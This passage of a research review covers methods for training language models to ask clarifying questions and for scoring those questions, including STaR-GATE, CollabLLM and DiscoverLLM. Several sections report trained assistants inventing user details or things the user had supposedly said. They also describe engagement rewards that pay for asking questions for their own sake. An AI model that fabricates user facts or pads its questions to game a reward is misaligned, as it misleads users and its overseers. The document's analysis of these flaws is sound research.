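3. The model in training sees the request and the person's name, but not the biography. It asks one to three questions, which a simulated user answers in character. The model holds ten such conversations for every combination of request and persona.
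4. The original, untrained model calculates how probable the oracle response is after each conversation. The conversation that makes it most probable goes into the training data.
5. Fine-tuning teaches the original model to ask the questions in the selected conversations. The resulting model then holds the conversations for the next round.

Training aims to maximise

$$J = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathbb{E}_{s_{ij}}\big[\log p_{\text{base}}(g_{ij} \mid t_i, s_{ij})\big]$$

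where $t_i$ is a request, $g_{ij}$ the oracle response to it for persona *j*, $s_{ij}$ a conversation with that persona, and $p_{\text{base}}$ the probability under the original model. Because the original model does the scoring in every round, the score can only rise if the conversations change.

The differences between conversations can be subtle. Suppose the oracle response for Zara has 150 tokens, and its log-probability is −310 after one conversation and −295 after another. The second conversation scores 15 higher, or 0.1 per token, which means each token is about 10% more probable on average.

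Andukuri and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 500 requests and 100 personas. They tested it on 50 other requests and 10 other personas.

Fine-tuning on questions alone made the model lose its ability to answer. Instead of advising Zara on her interview, it asked her how she planned to highlight her research experience. The researchers therefore added a response, written by the model from the previous round, to the end of each selected conversation. This regularisation keeps the model's way of responding close to what it was before.

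The oracle responses are the standard the questions have to meet, but they worked poorly for this purpose. They contain facts that never came up in the conversation, so the model learned to invent such facts. For example, it told Zara to practise her interview answers with her pet python, Nimbus, but she has no python. This version lost to the untrained model at first and later only matched it.

### What the win rate measures

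After two rounds, GPT-4 chose the trained model's response over the untrained model's in 72% of about 300 comparisons. It used the persona to judge which response better fit the user's background and preferences. The result held up fairly well when other models simulated the user. The win rate was 65% after two rounds with Mistral 7B and at best 62% with Gemma.

Better questions explain only part of the 72% win rate. When the trained model asked the questions but the untrained model wrote the response, the win rate was 57% after two rounds and 50% after three. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that the untrained model had not learned to use information from the conversation. If this plausible explanation is right, much of the gain comes from writing better responses to whatever the user says. Having the untrained model ask the questions and the trained model write the response would show how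 much.

The judge may also favour responses that are obviously personalised. In one published example, both models were told that Zara was an astrophysicist applying for a research position. The untrained model gave her ten sensible tips, several of them about astrophysics. The trained model began by praising her "passion for unraveling the mysteries of the universe", then suggested that she practise explaining her work simply, which she found hard. The suggestion is useful, but the praise only repeats her biography, and a judge given that biography could count both as signs of a good fit.

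### One model's words and the swapped personas

The training reward has a related weakness. It measures how well a conversation predicts one text, written in GPT-4's phrasing and based on its idea of what Zara wants. Another response could suit her equally well but have a low probability. Zhang and colleagues found with Llama 2 that likelihood can be a less reliable signal than checking answers, even where correct answers exist.

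The problem is smaller than it looks, because the method only compares conversations about the same case. If the oracle response contains a standard sentence about researching the employer, and that sentence is equally probable after every conversation, it doesn't affect which conversation scores highest. But a conversation could still score highest without revealing anything about Zara if it brings the wording closer to GPT-4's, for example by steering the model towards its usual kind of interview advice.

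Andukuri and colleagues tested for this with a control. They calculated how probable Zara's oracle response was after conversations in which a different persona had answered the questions. If the questions helped only by setting a topic or a style, another persona's answers should help just as much. Suppose a conversation raises the log-probability by 40 with Zara's own answers and by 25 with those of June, who owns a bistro in Brooklyn. Then 15 of the 40 would depend on who had answered.

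The oracle responses became more probable over the rounds in both conditions, but they remained much less probable with another persona's answers, so the questions did bring out information about the individual. The rise with swapped answers shows that some of the improvement was not specific to the person. Andukuri and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personas, since June and another character, Reece, both like cooking and music. Overlap may explain part of the rise, but the answers may also have made any detailed, friendly response more probable.

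The control can't show that the information matters to the person. The oracle told Zara to expect surprising interview questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving", and to find a calming routine, as sailing calms her. If the model asks about her hobbies and she mentions sailing, the sentence about sailing becomes more probable. June's answers would not have this effect, so the difference between the two conditions would grow, even though that sentence does little to prepare Zara for an interview. The model's instructions encouraged such questions by listing the user's background, interests and social life as topics to ask about.

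The swap is therefore good evidence against the objection that likelihood measures only phrasing, but it doesn't address the objection about GPT-4's idea of the person. Answering that objection would require a judge other than the oracle to assess the response. New evaluations could also use the swap with human judgments in place of likelihood.

In a smaller experiment, Llama 3 8B was used for every role, including the oracle, and the win rate after one round was 65%, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the oracle. A more capable oracle added little, so the oracle seems to be useful mainly because it has access to the persona.

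### Later ways of training on likelihood

STaR-GATE learns only from the best of the ten conversations, while *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) also uses the worst. After a round of fine-tuning, Dou and Liu paired the conversations with the highest and lowest likelihood and trained on these preference pairs with DPO, treating the questions and the final response as separate parts. GPT-4 again compared the results with those of the untrained model, this time with the two shown in both orders. The table shows the win rates as percentages.

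| Training method | Trained model's response first | Trained model's response second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without fine-tuning first | 74 | 49 | 61 |
| STaR-GATE | 82 | 66 | 74 |
| TO-GATE | 90 | 76 | 83 |

Changing the order of the responses being compared moved the win rate by 14 to 25 percentage points, more than the 9 points that separate the two better methods. Averaging over both orders removes most of this bias. Late in training, the oracle responses kept becoming more probable while the win rate, which measures judged fit, stopped improving consistently, even though GPT-4 had written the oracle responses and was also the judge.

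Both methods score whole conversations. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, instead reward each question by how much the answer raises the probability of the target, much as Deng and colleagues did for customer service. They trained small models on Twenty Questions, where the target is a secret word, and tested them on STaR-GATE's personas. These models' responses scored up to 15% higher than those of models rewarded only for whole games of Twenty Questions. This is some evidence that practice at finding a hidden fact helps models respond to personal requests.

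The personas were used only for testing, so the method never had to treat one oracle response as the target. Auzina and colleagues warn that training towards a single reference may reduce variety when a task has several good solutions. They also leave open whether the probability of one fixed text is a good measure of a model's beliefs about more subjective tasks.

### A rubric for each person

A rubric avoids the dependence on one text. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, gave each persona a value and a weight for every quality that matters to them in a particular task. The score of a response *r* is

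$$\text{PrefAlign}(r) = \sum_j w_j\, g_j(r, v_j)$$

where $v_j$ is what the person prefers on quality *j*, $w_j$ is how much they care, and $g_j$ is a grade of up to 5 from a model judge. The weights add up to 1. Suppose two patients both want reassurance and plain language, but the first gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the second gives them 0.3 and 0.7. A response with grades of 5 for reassurance and 2 for plain language scores 4.1 for the first patient and 2.9 for the second. The preferences can also change with the situation. Someone studying for a medical exam may want technical terms that they would not want in an emergency of their own.

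Li, Bose and colleagues tested 21 models released in 2025 or earlier on ten sets of exam-style questions. The models could ask up to five questions before responding, but asked fewer than 1.5 on average. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and question set, the responses written after asking fitted the person worse than responses written without any attempt to personalise. Asking more questions was associated with a better fit overall, but making the models ask more did not help in mathematics. Personalising also reduced the share of correct answers from 65.2% to 60.1%. Most of that drop occurred even when the models were given the person's preferences, so asking questions was not the main cause.

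These results show that asking can do harm when a model misuses the reply, but they depend on preferences and weights that language models made up. Three annotators agreed only moderately (0.46, where 1 is perfect) on which qualities were relevant to a sample of cases.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of profile to choose the questions. Its system, CAPE, learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together, so it can use an answer about one preference to update its estimates of others. In an invented example, users fall into two groups of equal size. In the first group, 90% want detail and 80% want worked examples. In the second, 20% want detail and 30% want worked examples. Before any questions, the probability that a user wants worked examples is 55%. If the user says they want detail, the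 probability that they belong to the first group rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 82%, which raises the probability that they want worked examples to 71%.

With five questions per user, CAPE's responses reached an alignment score of 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for a model trained by reinforcement learning. CAPE also adapted its questions more often. When two users gave different answers to the same question, it changed its follow-up 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for the reinforcement-learning model. Like the swapped personas, this check shows whether users' answers make any difference, and it needs no correct answer. A model that always asks the same five questions would fail it, but a model that adapts its questions can still ask poor ones.

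When the simulated user was cooperative and elaborated on every answer, the model trained with reinforcement learning also made up things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user went along with them. CAPE can't do this because it picks its questions from a fixed list, but the list also rules out unexpected questions, such as the one about a sister's sense of humour. And since language models invented the profiles, some of the patterns CAPE learns may be habits of those models, such as making everyone who likes detail also like worked examples.

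Few of these systems have faced real people. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, an assistant trained on simulated personas did.

Participants in that work, published in 2026, compared a personalised and a non-personalised response to the same situation and chose the one that felt more appropriate. They picked the personalised response in 62% of comparisons, often because it matched the timing or level of detail they wanted, or because the assistant asked before acting. This preference was modest, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the 72% and 83% that GPT-4 gave.

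### Words that mean different things to different people

People often state a preference using a word that means different things to different people. Someone who asks for a cozy bedtime story may want rain on the windows and a warm kitchen, or a story in which nothing bad happens. The assistant still has to find out what this person means by "cozy."

Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, call qualities such as "originality" soft attributes. In an essay, originality could mean new ideas, an unusual style or a surprising structure. The researchers define softness as the extent to which a description allows several valid interpretations, and point out that no ground truth exists for checking a clarification of a soft attribute. A word may also need clarifying for one user but not for another.

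The first test of the definition involved 62 people and 50 descriptions of school essays. Some participants wrote down how they understood a description, and others rated how soft it was. Descriptions with more distinct interpretations got higher softness ratings (correlation 0.73), although individual raters often disagreed. Clarifying a description step by step lowered its rating by an average of 1.94 points on a five-point scale. Adding a new aspect halfway through raised it by 0.73 points.

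The automatic estimate of softness starts with a language model writing ten ways to check an essay for a given quality. "Well structured" might mean that every paragraph has a topic sentence, or that the paragraphs follow a logical order. A program then calculates how many distinct readings the ten contain, from 1 if they are all the same to 10 if they have nothing in common. The estimates matched people's average ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.74). But they apply to the word in general, so they can't show which reading a particular user has in mind.

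Holter and colleagues built this estimate into Attrify, a system that turns a soft attribute into a small program for scoring texts. If the description is very soft, Attrify asks a clarifying question. Otherwise it proposes a program, which the user can accept, reject or refine. A study with 32 participants compared Attrify with a second system that used the same tools but proposed programs at every step.

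Participants felt about as able to express what they meant with Attrify as with the other system. When asked which they would use again, 12 chose Attrify, 16 chose the other system and 4 had no preference, but most of those who chose picked the one they had used last. Some found that a question made them think harder about what they valued. Another complained of Attrify's "fundamental absence of taste" after it kept asking them how to tell that an essay was good.

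Softness was also a poor score for the questions themselves. Within a topic, it rose after 85 replies and fell after 89. One participant began with "strong reasoning", then asked for empirical evidence, credible sources and a discussion that tied the findings together. The softness estimate rose from 39 to 62 out of 100 because each requirement added new ways to write the program. Yet a reader would know more about what the participant wanted after these replies than before them. A reward for reducing softness would have penalised the questions that drew out these requirements.

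User approval did not show how well the programs fit people either, since users accepted about 90% of the proposed programs with both systems. When the researchers ran the programs on 200 essays, they found that 63% of the programs relied on fixed lists of words and 38% gave more than half the essays a score of zero. A valid program can do either, but it seems unlikely that so many captured what people meant. Participants had mostly approved a plausible description of a program, much as GATE's participants had trusted their own descriptions until they saw the test cases.

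Holter and colleagues plan to have independent annotators check whether the programs match what participants said. For a quality such as originality, an annotator would still have to guess what the participant meant. The participant could look at the essays with the highest and lowest scores and say whether the order is right.

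## Scoring a question by how the whole conversation goes

Raters liked the diagrams from Sun and colleagues' assistant, but each one took about 20 turns of conversation. A score based only on the finished diagram doesn't measure that time, or whether the user enjoyed the process or nearly gave up.

Some researchers therefore score the whole conversation. They treat a question as one step in a collaboration and judge it by whether the task succeeded, how much time it took and what the experience was like for the user. *Building the Future of Collaborative AI* (Wu and Galley, 2025) illustrates this with a scene from the sitcom *Friends*. Rachel and Joey are discussing dating strategies, and she asks him where he grew up. He makes fun of the question, but a few turns later it has got him talking about himself, and he is impressed.

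### Crediting a response with what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, turned this view into a training method. For each response the assistant might give, a simulated user and the assistant carry on the conversation for a couple more turns. They do this several times, because the conversation could go in different directions. The response then gets the average score of all these conversations as its reward:

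$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here *m* is the response, *h* the conversation before it, *g* the user's goal, which the assistant can't see, and *f* a possible continuation. MR stands for multiturn-aware reward. The score of a whole conversation *t* has three terms:

$$R(t \mid g) = S(\text{final}(t), y_g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1] + J(t)$$

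- *S* is task success. It compares the final product of the conversation with a reference output $y_g$, such as a correct solution or an existing article.
- The middle term penalizes length. It multiplies the number of tokens the user has to read and write by λ, up to a maximum penalty of 1. For documents, λ was 0.0001, so every 1,000 tokens cost 0.1.
- *J* is a model judge's rating of the assistant's engagement with the user, from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues call this interactivity.

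Suppose someone asks for a blog post about learning to swim as an adult. The assistant could write a draft at once, or it could ask whether the post should tell a personal story or give practical advice. The table shows three invented continuations of each:

| First response | Task success | Tokens | Length penalty | Engagement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.30 | 2,600 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
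| Draft | 0.34 | 2,400 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Draft | 0.32 | 2,200 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Question | 0.40 | 1,800 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 1.02 |
| Question | 0.38 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Question | 0.27 | 2,600 | 0.26 | 0.6 | 0.61 |

In the last row, the user says they don't know, so the question only wastes time. But the question still averages 0.87 and the draft 0.58, so training favours the question. Without the engagement term, the gap between the two averages would be roughly the question's value of information minus the length penalty for asking it.

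In one real example from Wu and colleagues, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a language-processing library. The untrained model wrote one straight away, but its function also deleted punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The trained model first asked which version of NLTK the user had, which splitting method they wanted and how to handle errors. It also said it would leave the punctuation alone unless told otherwise. Its final code passed every test. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the untrained model's response, but the multi-turn reward was higher for the trained model's questions.

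The question about the NLTK version achieved very little, since the user didn't know which version they had, but it got the same credit as the other questions because they were all in the same message. The method assigns credit between messages more precisely than the reward weighting of Mukherjee and colleagues, which spreads credit evenly over a conversation.

This precision takes a lot of computing because each candidate response needs its own simulated continuations. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, avoid this by training a second model on the outcomes of finished conversations. One version of their method uses this model's estimates to divide the final reward among the turns. If a conversation scores 0.4 and its three turns get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the turns receive rewards of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08.

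### Results on three tasks

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. The simulated user's instructions told it to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. There were three tasks:

- **Documents.** The user wants an article. The researchers took 100 articles from Medium, a blogging platform, and measured how similar the assistant's final text was to the original.
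- **Code.** The user wants a program that solves one of 600 problems. The measure was the share that passed the problem's tests.
- **Mathematics.** The user wants the solution to one of 200 difficult competition problems, and a model judge checks the final answer.

Similarity was measured with BLEU, which is based on how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a reference text. All scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO. In online DPO, the model generates new preference pairs as it trains.

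| Model | Documents: BLEU | Documents: engagement | Code: passed | Mathematics: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 46 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Untrained, prompted to ask | 35.0 | 62 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 68 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 78 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 36.4 | 82 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

Training improved every measure and also shortened the conversations. For documents, the assistant's average output fell from 2,490 tokens per conversation to 2,000 after PPO or online DPO. Wu and colleagues report 18.5% better task performance than the best untrained version, but this is an average of relative gains of 5% for documents, 18% for code and 32% for mathematics. The gain in mathematics amounts to eight more problems solved out of 200.

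When training models to write documents, the researchers also varied how many future turns they simulated to calculate the reward, from none to three. Simulating more turns generally made the documents more similar to the originals and the conversations shorter. Rewards based only on the immediate response did worse, even when they included all three terms of the formula. The differences in similarity were small, though, with every version scoring between 36.0 and 37.3. Wu and colleagues chose two future turns as a compromise between performance and the amount of computing needed, with three sampled continuations per response.

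### One article as the right answer

BLEU measures how closely a draft matches the wording of the original article, but a creative task can have many good results. Two good posts about learning to swim may share few phrases. If the original opens with the smell of chlorine, a draft that opens with a seven-year-old overtaking the author in the next lane gets no credit for that opening, even if the user loves it. A question that led to this opening would therefore score lower than one that led to the smell of chlorine.

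The simulated user adds to the problem because it also sees the original article. Its instructions forbid copying the article but describe it as what the user considers satisfactory, so its replies steer the assistant towards the text that the score rewards. As with Zhang and colleagues' simulated users, a question can score well by drawing out hints about a text that a real user wouldn't have.

BLEU may still be useful as a rough signal. All the candidate responses to a request are compared with the same article, and a draft about the wrong subject will share fewer phrases with it. But a draft can be relevant and still fail as creative writing. A rise in BLEU from 35.0 to 38.5 could mean that the assistant learned more about what the user wanted, or only that its phrasing became more typical of Medium posts.

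This objection applies to the measure, not to scoring whole conversations. The formula works with any measure of task success, and Wu and Galley suggest clarity or persuasiveness for writing. Researchers have been slow to switch, though, and in 2026 Wang and colleagues still scored documents by BLEU against a single goal article.

### What the engagement score rewards

The engagement score doesn't depend on a right answer, but it may reward asking questions for its own sake. The judge's instructions reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" and give the bottom mark to one that asks few. An assistant can therefore raise its reward by asking more, whether or not the answers improve the document. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a commentary on CollabLLM, points out that the measure has no formal definition. It suggests starting from research on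 how people establish mutual understanding, for example by acknowledging what the other person said and giving a relevant reply.

If the reward formula is applied to the test averages for documents, the untrained model would score 0.322 − 0.249 + 0.46 = 0.533 and the online DPO model would score 0.368 − 0.200 + 0.92 = 1.088. Higher engagement accounts for 0.46 of the 0.555 difference, or 83%. The PPO model produced the documents closest to the originals, but it would score 0.965, lower than the online DPO model.

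This calculation is rough, partly because the test averages count only the assistant's tokens. Rewards in Wu and colleagues' document training data were also much lower, averaging 0.312 for preferred responses and 0.246 for rejected ones, so engagement may have counted for less in training.

Some results do suggest that trained models ask too often. Wu and colleagues trained a model on code and tested it on questions about short stories. After training, the share of ambiguous questions it asked to clarify rose from 16% to 53%, but the share of clear ones also rose, from 10% to 28%. The test doesn't show whether the engagement term caused this, and the model also had no practice with this kind of question.

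An engagement score can also fail to measure what a question achieves, even if the model judge is reliable. *Ask to Be Sure* (Bai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares two responses to someone who wanted a comedy film. Their engagement scores were similar, 0.9 and 0.8, but the first exchange reduced the assistant's uncertainty about what to recommend by 1.73 bits and the second by only 0.73. Bai and colleagues then trained one assistant with CollabLLM's reward and another with a reward based on the fall in uncertainty after each exchange. The second assistant found the right film slightly more often in simulated conversations (27.9% against 26.6% on one dataset, 31.6% against 30.0% on another), although calculating its reward didn't require knowing the right film.

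In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) used a reward equal to the task score minus a small penalty for the number of user turns and the length of the messages, with no term for engagement. Before their assistant shows a draft, it predicts the user's reply and revises the draft if it predicts a complaint. On writing tasks, it scored 6.5% higher than the strongest alternative. When Zeng and colleagues encouraged the assistant to ask more questions, its task score fell in writing, code and mathematics.

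A reward for engagement is easier to defend if users value the engagement itself. Someone might enjoy talking through a story with an assistant even if the final text is no better for it. But then the judge's rating should agree with what users say about the experience, and only people can confirm that. (With simulated users whose wishes were still unformed, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, found that CollabLLM scored higher on engagement than its base model but satisfied slightly fewer wishes.)

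### A trial with 201 writers

The best reply to both objections is a test Wu and colleagues ran with people, which used neither BLEU nor the engagement judge. They recruited 201 crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned each a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic and made private notes about what they wanted to write, then worked on the document with one of three anonymous assistants: the untrained model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. They rated the interaction from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges, and at the end they rated the document and the interaction as a whole.

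Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model, and reduced the time by 15.6% compared with the prompted model. The satisfaction figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, since 56.9% of CollabLLM's users rated their document "very good" (9 or 10), against 39.3% of the untrained model's users. These percentages fit 33 of 58 people and 24 of 61, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

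Average ratings differed much less. According to Microsoft's blog post *CollabLLM*, CollabLLM scored 0.12 points higher than the better of the other two assistants for the document and 0.14 points higher for the interaction. CollabLLM's documents averaged 8.50, so people were already fairly happy with what the other assistants produced.

In their comments, one participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", and others liked that it helped them focus on one part of a story at a time. Several complaints were about the models' questions. One user said the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over", and another said CollabLLM asked them to repeat information they had already given. Some also found CollabLLM's writing bland. A user of the untrained model complained that it agreed with almost everything and there was no discussion.

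The trial is good evidence that imperfect scores can train an assistant that people like to write with. It doesn't show that either score was necessary, because the researchers didn't test a version trained without BLEU or one trained without the engagement term. The conditions also favoured an assistant that asks questions, because participants had to complete at least eight exchanges and the instructions encouraged them to answer its questions. A participant who wanted a quick draft without a conversation could only have shown this through the ratings.

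A later trial had less encouraging results. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran an adapted version of Wu and colleagues' writing study with 283 people. At every turn, participants chose between two assistants' responses, shown side by side. An assistant trained with a role-playing simulated user, the kind CollabLLM used, won 50.6% of comparisons with the same model without that training, no better than chance. Another, trained with a simulated user that was itself trained on real people's messages, won 58.1%.

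Suh and colleagues used a smaller model and a reward from model judges alone, so their trial doesn't directly contradict Wu and colleagues' result. Having people choose between responses at every turn also puts questions at a disadvantage, as single-turn ranking does when developers collect preferences. A fairer trial would have each person write one document with each assistant and choose between the two at the end.

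## When users do not yet know what they want

The writers in Wu and colleagues' trial made private notes about what they wanted to write before they met their assistants. Many people who turn to an assistant couldn't write such notes because they don't yet know what they want. This is a problem for all the earlier ways of scoring a question, which rely on a correct answer, a hidden detail, a persona's rubric or a reference article. Each of these represents something definite that the user already wants and that the question is meant to draw out, but in creative work the user may not have anything definite in mind.

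Kim and colleagues describe someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal. The user feels that it is wrong but can't say why, so they suggest "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what kind, and they don't know. An emotional draft is too much, and a toned-down one is too distant. The user realises only after several more turns that they want an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained. The emotional and toned-down drafts helped them reach that answer, which they could not have given if asked about the tone at the start.

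### Aims that come from making

Research on design offers an explanation for this. *Kinds of Seeing in Designing* (Schön and Wiggins, 1992) describes a first-year architecture student, called Petra, designing a school. She had drawn six classroom units and found them "too small in scale to do much with", so she changed them into three L-shapes. Only after drawing the L-shapes did she notice that each one put two neighbouring grades side by side, and that together they made a space that was "more of a home base". She liked both effects, although neither seems to have been her reason for the change.

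Schön and Wiggins conclude that Petra formed her intention partly by designing. They argue that she could not have stated it all beforehand, because she didn't know which aspects of the school a change would affect until she saw the result, and she could not have kept every aspect in mind at once. But she could judge a drawing when she saw it, which people can do without being able to state the rules they judge by. In a talk the same year, Schön called what designers learn from their own sketches the situation's "back-talk".

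Petra knew some of what she wanted from the start. She said that grouping the grades was "what I wanted to do educationally anyway", so she could probably have given a useful answer to a question about which grades belonged together, but a question about a home base might have meant nothing to her yet. The example is only a few sentences from one student, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't prove it.

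Linda Flower and John Hayes made a similar case about writing in 1981. Kim and colleagues cite them for the view that writers develop their goals while they compose, and take from them the idea that people "create a hierarchical network of goals". But both theories are about people who make their own drafts. Petra drew the L-shapes herself, whereas someone who uses a language model mostly looks at what the assistant has made.

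### From an animal to a cat

Kim and colleagues turned the theory into a training method, DiscoverLLM. Its simulated user has wishes arranged in trees, with general wishes at the top and more specific ones below. In their example, the user knows only that they want a poem that includes an animal. "A pet" is below "an animal", and "a cat" and "indoors" are below "a pet". The user can discover a wish only after discovering the one above it.

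A wish is undiscovered, emerging or discovered, and its state limits what the user can say:

- If the user has discovered "a pet", they can ask for one.
- If "a pet" is emerging, they can only hint at it, for example with "maybe a smaller animal?"
- If "a pet" is undiscovered, they can say that the subject doesn't feel right but not what would be better.

After every response, a language model checks which of the user's wishes the assistant has addressed. A wish becomes discovered if a draft or sample satisfies it, or if a question or suggestion raises it directly. The user can also learn what they want partly by seeing related alternatives that they don't want. Each wish has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and every related alternative counts 0.25 towards it. If the threshold for "a pet" is 0.6, a response that offers a wolf and a gull brings the total to 0.5, and one more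 wild animal will move the wish from undiscovered to emerging.

The reward for a response *r* at turn *t* is

$$R(r_t) = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \min[\lambda \cdot \max(0,\, \text{tokens}(r_t) - \tau),\, 1]$$

where $|I_t|$ is the number of wishes discovered by turn *t*. Each new one adds 1. The rest is a penalty for length, with λ at 0.001 and τ at 250 tokens in most of the training, so 100 tokens beyond the first 250 cost 0.1. The penalty can't exceed 1.

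The table applies the formula to five invented responses. The user knows only that they want an animal, and no near miss has yet changed the state of any wish.

| Response | Tokens | Newly discovered | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What kind of animal would you like?" | 20 | None | 0 |
| "Should it be a wild animal or a pet?" | 20 | Pet | 1 |
| A poem about a wolf | 350 | None | −0.1 |
| Three openings, about a wolf, a gull and a dog | 450 | Pet | 0.8 |
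| A poem about a cat asleep in a kitchen | 350 | Pet, cat, indoors | 2.9 |

The two questions look similar, but only one mentions a pet. A clarifying question helps this user only if it mentions something they will recognise as what they want. The dog in the three openings helps in the same way, because the user can then say that they would like a pet, though perhaps not a dog. If the assistant then suggests a cat, a rabbit and a parrot, the user discovers that they want a cat. The cat poem scores highest because the assistant happened to guess right, but an assistant that guesses will often choose the wrong animal, such as a wolf.

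To produce training data, Kim and colleagues had two larger models respond to the simulated user at every turn. One was GPT-4o-mini with no special instructions, and the other was GPT-4.1 with instructions to explore. The response with the higher reward became the preferred one, and the conversation continued from that response. The researchers then trained small models on these conversations with supervised fine-tuning, on the preference pairs with DPO, or on both. One model, Qwen3-8B, also had a final stage of GRPO, which applied the reward to its own responses.

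In creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave the preferred response in 73% of turns, so part of what the small models learned may be to write like GPT-4.1. A control model trained to always prefer GPT-4.1's response, regardless of reward, would show how much the reward adds.

### Assistants with undecided users

Kim and colleagues tested the method on stories, news articles and simple drawings written as code, with five turns per conversation. Their discovery score leaves out wishes that every assistant uncovered and wishes that none did. Suppose a user has 20 wishes, every assistant uncovers the same 4, and no assistant uncovers another 6. An assistant that uncovers 9 then scores (9 − 4) / (20 − 4 − 6) = 50%. The score is useful for ranking assistants, but it isn't the share of all wishes discovered, and it could change if the comparison included another assistant.

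These results are for Qwen3-8B in creative writing. "Satisfied" is based on how many of the most specific wishes the final text met. A model judge rated engagement, much as for CollabLLM.

| Version | Discovery | Satisfied | Engagement | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.2 | 30.4 | 36.2 | 3,410 |
| Untrained, prompted to explore | 39.0 | 30.8 | 62.9 | 3,010 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.9 | 31.0 | 90.4 | 1,590 |
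| DPO | 42.6 | 33.5 | 70.5 | 3,100 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 44.0 | 33.4 | 72.1 | 2,870 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | 45.2 | 33.7 | 83.1 | 2,050 |

Full training raised discovery by 10 points over the untrained model and by 6 over prompting alone. The final stories improved less, satisfying only 3.3 points more of the specific wishes. Kim and colleagues say that five turns are too few to satisfy every wish when users start out undecided, and that the options the assistants offered were often too similar to help.

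The same instructions to support discovery lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score slightly in creative writing (from 38.2 to 37.7) and more clearly in drawing (from 45.6 to 40.0). When given these instructions, Qwen offered concrete options, while Llama mainly asked clarifying questions that its users couldn't answer. CollabLLM, which is Llama trained with rewards for whole conversations, did the same and scored 37.3 in creative writing, no better than Llama without that training.

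Kim and colleagues designed the simulated users to be unable to answer open questions, so an assistant that asked such questions was bound to do badly. The result shows how such an assistant would do if real users were like this, but it isn't evidence that they are.

Kim and colleagues ran a fairer comparison using CollabLLM's own kind of simulated user, who has a finished article in mind. The assistant trained for discovery produced documents closer to the article than CollabLLM did (BLEU of 27.4 against 21.4) and got a higher engagement score. On ambiguous factual queries, the two were nearly equal (F1 of 20.2 and 19.7). So training for undecided users did not make the assistant worse for users who know what they want, at least on 50 articles and 800 queries.

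The advantage over other assistants also held when GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 played the undecided user, and on tasks outside its training, such as travel plans. But all of those tests used the same kind of tree.

### High engagement without discovery

The judge rated the version of Qwen with only supervised fine-tuning an excellent collaborator, giving it by far the highest engagement score, 90.4. But that version also had the lowest discovery score, 34.9, and was slightly worse than the untrained model at helping users find out what they wanted.

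Kim and colleagues trace this to how often the assistants explored. They had a language model label each turn as divergent if it offered several options or asked questions, or convergent if it worked on a single draft. The untrained model's turns were all convergent in 91% of three-turn runs, while the fine-tuned model's were all divergent in 43%. The best versions alternated more between the two. An assistant that keeps offering new directions never develops any of them, and developing one often helps users discover what else they want. For example, someone who has decided on a poem about a cat may need to read a full draft before realizing that the cat should be indoors.

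A judge who rates how well the assistant involves the user will rate constant exploring highly. A reward based on engagement alone would have picked the worst of the six versions of Qwen. Llama has the same problem on the unfamiliar tasks, where supervised fine-tuning lowered its discovery score from 47.8 to 35.0. These results are the clearest evidence so far that an engagement score can reward the wrong behaviour.

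### When people need an example or an explanation

Real people may not resemble these simulated users. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant. The assistant asked them ten questions about features such as price, neckline and material. For each question, they could answer, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation.

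None of the 25 people answered every question outright. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Different people needed help with different features. This supports the claim that an open question is often not enough, even for something as ordinary as a sweater.

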